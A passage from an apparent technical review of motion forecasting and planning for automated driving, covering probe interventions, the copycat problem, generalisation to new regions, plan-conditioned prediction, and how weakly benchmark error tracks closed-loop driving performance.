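Jeon and colleagues then compared the probe's output shortly before collisions with its average over all driving. For the behaviour-cloning policy, the signal was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before impact, and concentrated near the car only in the final second. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, though it had far fewer collisions. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 1.9 seconds to stop and is still moving at 7 m/s after one second.

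This sample includes only episodes that ended in a crash, so it excludes those in which a policy detected a danger early and avoided it. The result therefore describes how these policies crash, but not how often they detect danger late.

In another test, Jeon and colleagues removed vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes and let the policies drive. With no other vehicles, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goal, even though an empty road should be easier. They conclude that the policies partly depend on other vehicles for the wrong reasons, but note that the training data contain few scenes with a single car, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the decline in performance, as it may for forecasts after neighbours are removed from a recording. The decline was smaller for policies trained on more data.

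### Correcting a wrong prediction

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Jeon and colleagues tested use by changing the information. They took the vector $g$ of one neighbour in an early layer and pushed it towards a chosen future position:

$$g'=g+\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}w_s$$

Here $w_s$ is the probe's row of weights for the chosen square at future moment $s$, $S$ is the set of future moments, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A second probe then decoded the car's own planned positions from a later layer.

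In some scenes, the neighbour's predicted path was moved into the car's way to check whether the plan changed to avoid it. In others, the network's wrong prediction for the neighbour was replaced with the right one to see whether the plan improved.

| Network | Plan avoided the new conflict | Plan improved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
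| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The plans changed in about 60% of cases, so predictions about neighbours affect them. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because the experiment changes the information and measures the effect. The evidence that better predictions lead to better plans is weaker. Correcting predictions helped in 20 of 34 cases, but the paper gives only a few examples, not a count, to compare this with random changes. It also doesn't test in simulation whether the corrected networks crash less.

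Behaviour cloning changed its path in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases that called for speeding up. The reinforcement-learning policy sped up in 11 of 16 such cases, and SMART in 13 of 18.

### Copying past motion

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and its position is recorded ten times a second. The rule "do the same as in the last frame" is right in 299 of the 300 frames and wrong only when the car pulls away. A network that learns this rule gets a low average error without learning anything about traffic lights.

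A network that imitates a driver can often work out the driver's previous action from the history, and copying it is easier than responding to the scene. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem. The paper measured how well past actions alone predict the next one, and the imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's in every case. According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), networks that receive a history sometimes perform worse than those that receive only the latest observation.

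Copying the recent past does more harm in driving than in forecasting. A forecaster's history comes from a real driver, so the next recorded frame corrects any mistake. When a network drives, its history consists of its own actions. If it stops for no reason, its recent past shows a stationary car, and copying that past keeps it stopped.

Attention over past moments does not prevent copying, because a network can still attend to the most recent motion and copy it. STA-LSTM gave nearly all its temporal weight to the last second, and Makansi and colleagues found that most of their models' accuracy came from the target's own past. Neither result proves that the models copy, since recent motion is also a good guide to future motion in ordinary traffic.

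The problem still affects current systems. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes an open driving model, explains that a network given the car's speed tends to hold that speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows. To counter this, the network first learns to perceive the scene from camera images alone and receives the car's speed only afterwards.

Points along the intended route are added last, because the network can copy those too. Training hides each of the three points with a probability of 91%, so about three quarters of the examples (0.91³) contain none. KE:SAI found that adding the route points last worked better than including them from the start with the same amount of computation.

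### Rare manoeuvres and close interactions

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so networks train on few examples of anything else. Reversing made up less than 1% of paths in the data Jeon and colleagues used. With 80,000 training scenes, the behaviour-cloning policy's vectors raised the probe's accuracy at one second by 11.5 percentage points for straight driving, 8.3 for turns and 5.2 for reversing.

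Collecting more ordinary driving data helps only up to a point. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that errors on turns fell steadily up to 8,192 hours of training data and then began to level off.

Close interactions are also harder to predict. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained three attention-based predictors on four datasets and tested them on a fifth, nuPlan. Wayformer's average error rose from 0.57 metres on nuPlan as a whole to 0.87 metres in simulations of 50 scenes in which the automated car and another road user had to react to each other. MTR's rose from 0.64 to 0.94 metres.

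Assuming constant velocity gave about the same error in both tests (3.00 and 2.93 metres), so the interactive scenes did not simply contain more complicated motion. Part of the increase may come from the simulation, in which the automated car could leave its recorded path but the other cars replayed theirs. A neighbouring car might therefore brake for a car that was no longer there, which no predictor could foresee from the simulated scene.

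### New cities and countries

Park and colleagues greatly reduced QCNet's error on Korean roads by retraining its decoder on local data. Retraining the whole network worked less well, with a final error of 0.72 metres instead of 0.44, perhaps because the Korean dataset is small. Their headline 66% improvement in average error compares the retrained model with one trained only on Korean data, so it measures the benefit of training on American data first, not the error added by moving to a new country.

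That loss of accuracy is hard to estimate because there is no American score over the same four-second horizon, and QCNet received two seconds of history in Korea instead of the five it was trained with. Some of the initial error may therefore come from the shorter history rather than from Korean roads or drivers.

Losses were much smaller in other tests. When Bouzidi and colleagues tested their predictors on nuPlan instead of the four training datasets, MTR's average error rose only from 0.60 to 0.64 metres and Wayformer's from 0.50 to 0.57. They attribute the small increases to the variety of the training data.

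In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) trained DrivoR, a planner that works directly from camera images, without any data from Pittsburgh and then tested it there. It scored 42.7 out of 100, compared with 39.0 for the version trained with Pittsburgh data. New streets alone may matter less than a combined change of country, sensors and data format.

Updating a predictor for a new place can also make it less accurate elsewhere. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward zero-forget continual learning for interactive trajectory prediction* that predictors which learn from a stream of new data start to fail on some individual cases they had handled before. Their model adds new parts instead of overwriting old ones. It forgot nothing when the input specified which set of data each scene belonged to, but a car on the road would have to infer this. Park and colleagues did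 not test whether their adapted model still worked in the United States.

### What a recording cannot show

A recording contains one course of events, in which everyone responded to what the recording car did. Suppose that car waited at a merge and the driver behind the gap kept going. The data cannot show whether that driver would have braked if the car had pulled out. If a planner pulls out in a replay of the scene, the other car still keeps going and the replay counts a collision. In a different scene, the recorded driver may have braked for the merging car. In the replay, that driver brakes even if the planner waits, opening a gap for no apparent reason. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) explains that replay removes the causal link between the car's actions and the response of the traffic.

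Most benchmarks have the same limit. They score forecasts that models make without the automated car's plan, although, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey, that plan affects what the neighbours do. Plan-conditioned prediction adds the plan $A$ to the model's input, so that it estimates

$$P(Y\mid X,A)\quad\text{instead of}\quad P(Y\mid X)$$

where $X$ is the recorded past and $Y$ the neighbours' future. A planner can then compare the likely response to pulling out with the likely response to waiting. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) lists PRECOG and PiP among the models that take this approach.

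Conditioning does not fully solve the problem, because human drivers choose their moves using information that the model lacks. Suppose 70% of drivers would let a merging car in. Human drivers can often tell who will yield, from a wave or a small hesitation, so they merge in front of 90% of the drivers who would yield and only 10% of those who would not. In 100 encounters, that gives 63 merges where the other driver yields and 3 where the other driver does not, so a model trained on these recordings predicts that a driver will yield to a merging car about 95% of the time. If an automated car that cannot recognise the signals relies on this prediction and merges every time, only 70% of drivers will yield.

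*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that conditioning on an action does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody took. Identifying that response requires further causal assumptions, or data in which the car's choices did not depend on hidden signals.

A second problem is that a neighbour in the forecast can react to a move that the automated car has not yet begun. MotionLM's step-by-step forecasts avoid this. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that earlier work has measured such premature reactions. A fixed plan also prevents the car from changing its decision. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) therefore moves all vehicles forward in short steps, and both the plan and the forecasts can change at each step.

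Step-by-step predictors such as SMART suit this method. *INTERACT* (2026) makes SMART's predictions depend on the car's plan without retraining the model or changing its architecture, so it keeps its accuracy. Earlier planners learned their own conditional predictors, which were often less accurate than dedicated prediction models.

Results in simulation are encouraging. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, forecast how neighbours would respond to each action the car is considering. They report safer and more efficient driving than with a planner that forecasts first and then plans. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation* reports that training with simulated traffic that reacts to the car reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% on the DeepScenario data. But a model determines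 how the simulated neighbours yield, so these gains carry over to the road only to the extent that the model resembles real drivers.

### Benchmark error and driving performance

A forecast also changes the traffic it predicts. If it leads the automated car to brake, the car behind brakes too, and the traffic no longer matches the recording. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this difference the dynamics gap.

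Researchers connected eight predictors to two planners in a simulator with reactive traffic and ran 50 scenarios for each. The RVO planner makes a single forecast per step and uses it to avoid collisions, while DESPOT searches through many possible futures. The driving score averages safety, speed and comfort. All the learned predictors were trained on data from the same simulator, so unfamiliar traffic does not explain the results.

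Average error on the fixed dataset was not significantly related to driving performance. With the DESPOT planner, higher error even tended to accompany better driving. When Tran and colleagues instead measured each predictor's error during the drives in which it was used, lower error was associated with better driving for both planners. By their calculation, the dynamics gap explains 77.0% of the mismatch between dataset error and driving performance for RVO and 70.3% for DESPOT.

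These percentages cannot be added together. By the same method, scoring several predicted paths instead of one explains 70% of the mismatch for RVO, so the two factors overlap heavily. The published changes also imply a correlation of about −0.5 between error and driving performance for DESPOT, which could easily arise by chance with eight predictors. The finding that dataset error failed to rank the predictors is better supported than the estimate of why it failed.

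Computing time had a large effect with DESPOT, which needs many forecasts per decision. The right-hand column shows the driving score when the simulator ran at one thirtieth of real speed, which gave slow predictors more time:

| Predictor | Time per forecast (s) | Driving score, real time | Driving score, slowed simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.779 |
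| LSTM | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (attention) | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Nearest recorded tracks | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, the simplest rules did best because they left the planner the most time to search. HiVT nearly matched them when the planner had plenty of time. Faster hardware would narrow the gap in the middle column but not in the last one.

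### Small models and different planners

Bouzidi and colleagues ran a similar test with newer predictors, again with two planners. One uses only each neighbour's most likely path. The other, a contingency planner, prepares a separate response to each of several possible paths and delays choosing between them as long as it can. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the car causes a collision. "Mini" marks a version with 50% to 86% fewer parameters.

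| Predictor | Average error on nuPlan (m) | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded future | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.57 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.57 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBots | 0.69 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| AutoBots-Mini | 1.05 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules | 1.85–3.00 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

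The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. With the single-path planner, simple motion rules scored as well as MTR, and collisions still occurred in 12% of scenes even with perfect forecasts. With the contingency planner, every learned predictor beat the simple rules, but the most accurate one did not produce the best driving. More accurate prediction therefore seems to improve driving up to a point, and only if the planner can use more than one predicted path.

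The smaller differences are uncertain because the test had only 50 scenes. MTR-Mini's collision rate of 2% and MTR's 8% represent one collision and four collisions. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, which made a perfect forecast possible but left the dynamics gap out of the test.

AutoBots did badly with the single-path planner, although its error was close to MTR's. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that its forecasts changed too much from one moment to the next. AutoBots' predicted endpoints jumped about twice as far between steps as MTR's, relative to the neighbour's speed. A planner that follows only the most likely path then has to keep changing course. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between such jumps and driving performance, but they used other planners.

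### Evidence that lower error improves driving

Waymo researchers reached a more favourable conclusion in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained versions of one transformer design with different amounts of computation, then adapted them to drive along a given route in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others reacted to the traffic around them. As computation increased, forecasting error and driving failures both fell.

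The report argues that earlier studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training loss, and that any of these differences could hide the link between forecast accuracy and driving performance. Both findings can be true, since more training may improve both forecasts and driving within one design, even if a leaderboard of different designs is little help in predicting which one drives best.

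A model that imitates people better will do better on both measures in the Waymo study, because a drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The forecasting network itself does the driving in this test, so the result does not show that a better predictor helps a separate planner.

### Planners without a separate forecast

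Many planners in 2026 no longer have a predictor that engineers can test separately. *Lao Siji* (2026) compares several families of these end-to-end systems. UniAD still has distinct modules inside one network. Other systems build on language models, simulate the future with a learned world model, or propose many paths for the car and score them.

DrivoR, described in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026), belongs to the last group. It compresses the camera images into a small set of tokens. One transformer decoder attends to these tokens to propose paths for the car, and a second scores each path for qualities such as safety, comfort and progress. Any forecast of the neighbours is only implicit in the computation of those scores.

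This makes errors harder to trace. In a system with a separate predictor, engineers can tell a bad forecast from a bad plan by comparing each neighbour's predicted motion with its actual motion. A low safety score from DrivoR shows that the network rates a path as risky, but not which road user is the reason. Attention weights help little, because they apply to compressed image tokens that need not correspond to single vehicles. The intervention by Jeon and colleagues has no direct equivalent here, because it needs a separate vector for each neighbour.

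Testing then has to cover the whole car, and the available tests differ in how much the traffic reacts. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the first version of NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, as essentially an open-loop test. The planner produces one four-second path, and NAVSIM checks it for collisions with replayed traffic, progress and comfort. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, and its simulated traffic reacts along whole routes. AlpaSim renders realistic camera images as the car moves, but in the track that *Lao Siji* used, the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

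Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results on these benchmarks. Distance from the recorded path had no reliable link with Bench2Drive scores across seven planners. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give −0.14. NAVSIM's score correlated much more strongly with Bench2Drive scores, at 0.90 across eight planners. Of its components, progress along the route had the strongest correlation with closed-loop driving (0.83). Collision avoidance had a weaker one (0.45), partly because nearly all the planners scored above 98% on it.

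Löwens and colleagues show how that correlation can mislead. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored impressions from earlier drives at the same place. This version, MemoryDrivoR, has information about the road and about how busy it usually is, but none about the traffic actually present:

| Planner | NAVSIM v1 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR with cameras | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| MemoryDrivoR | 91.1 | 34.7 |
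| DrivoR without cameras or memory | 72.9 | 11.6 |

A planner that could not see other vehicles lost less than three points on NAVSIM. It drove more slowly where traffic was likely, and the car's starting speed and acceleration often indicated what the human driver would do next. For example, if the car was already braking, continuing to brake was usually right. NAVSIM therefore partly rewards copycat behaviour.

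On Bench2Drive, cars start from rest and routes last much longer, which removes most of that help. The eight planners in the correlation study could all detect the traffic, so their NAVSIM scores could rank them without measuring how well they react to it. Even with cameras, DrivoR scored higher than all eight on NAVSIM but lower than six of them on Bench2Drive, although Löwens and colleagues used their own reimplementation on Bench2Drive.

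DrivoR and MemoryDrivoR were also tested in RealEngine, a simulator that can add vehicles to recorded scenes. With replayed traffic, DrivoR scored 88.2 and MemoryDrivoR 72.3. In 21 tests with an added vehicle in conflict with the car, DrivoR scored 53.8 and MemoryDrivoR 28.1. DrivoR scored 63.9 in another 28 tests, where two copies of the same planner shared the road and had to react to each other.
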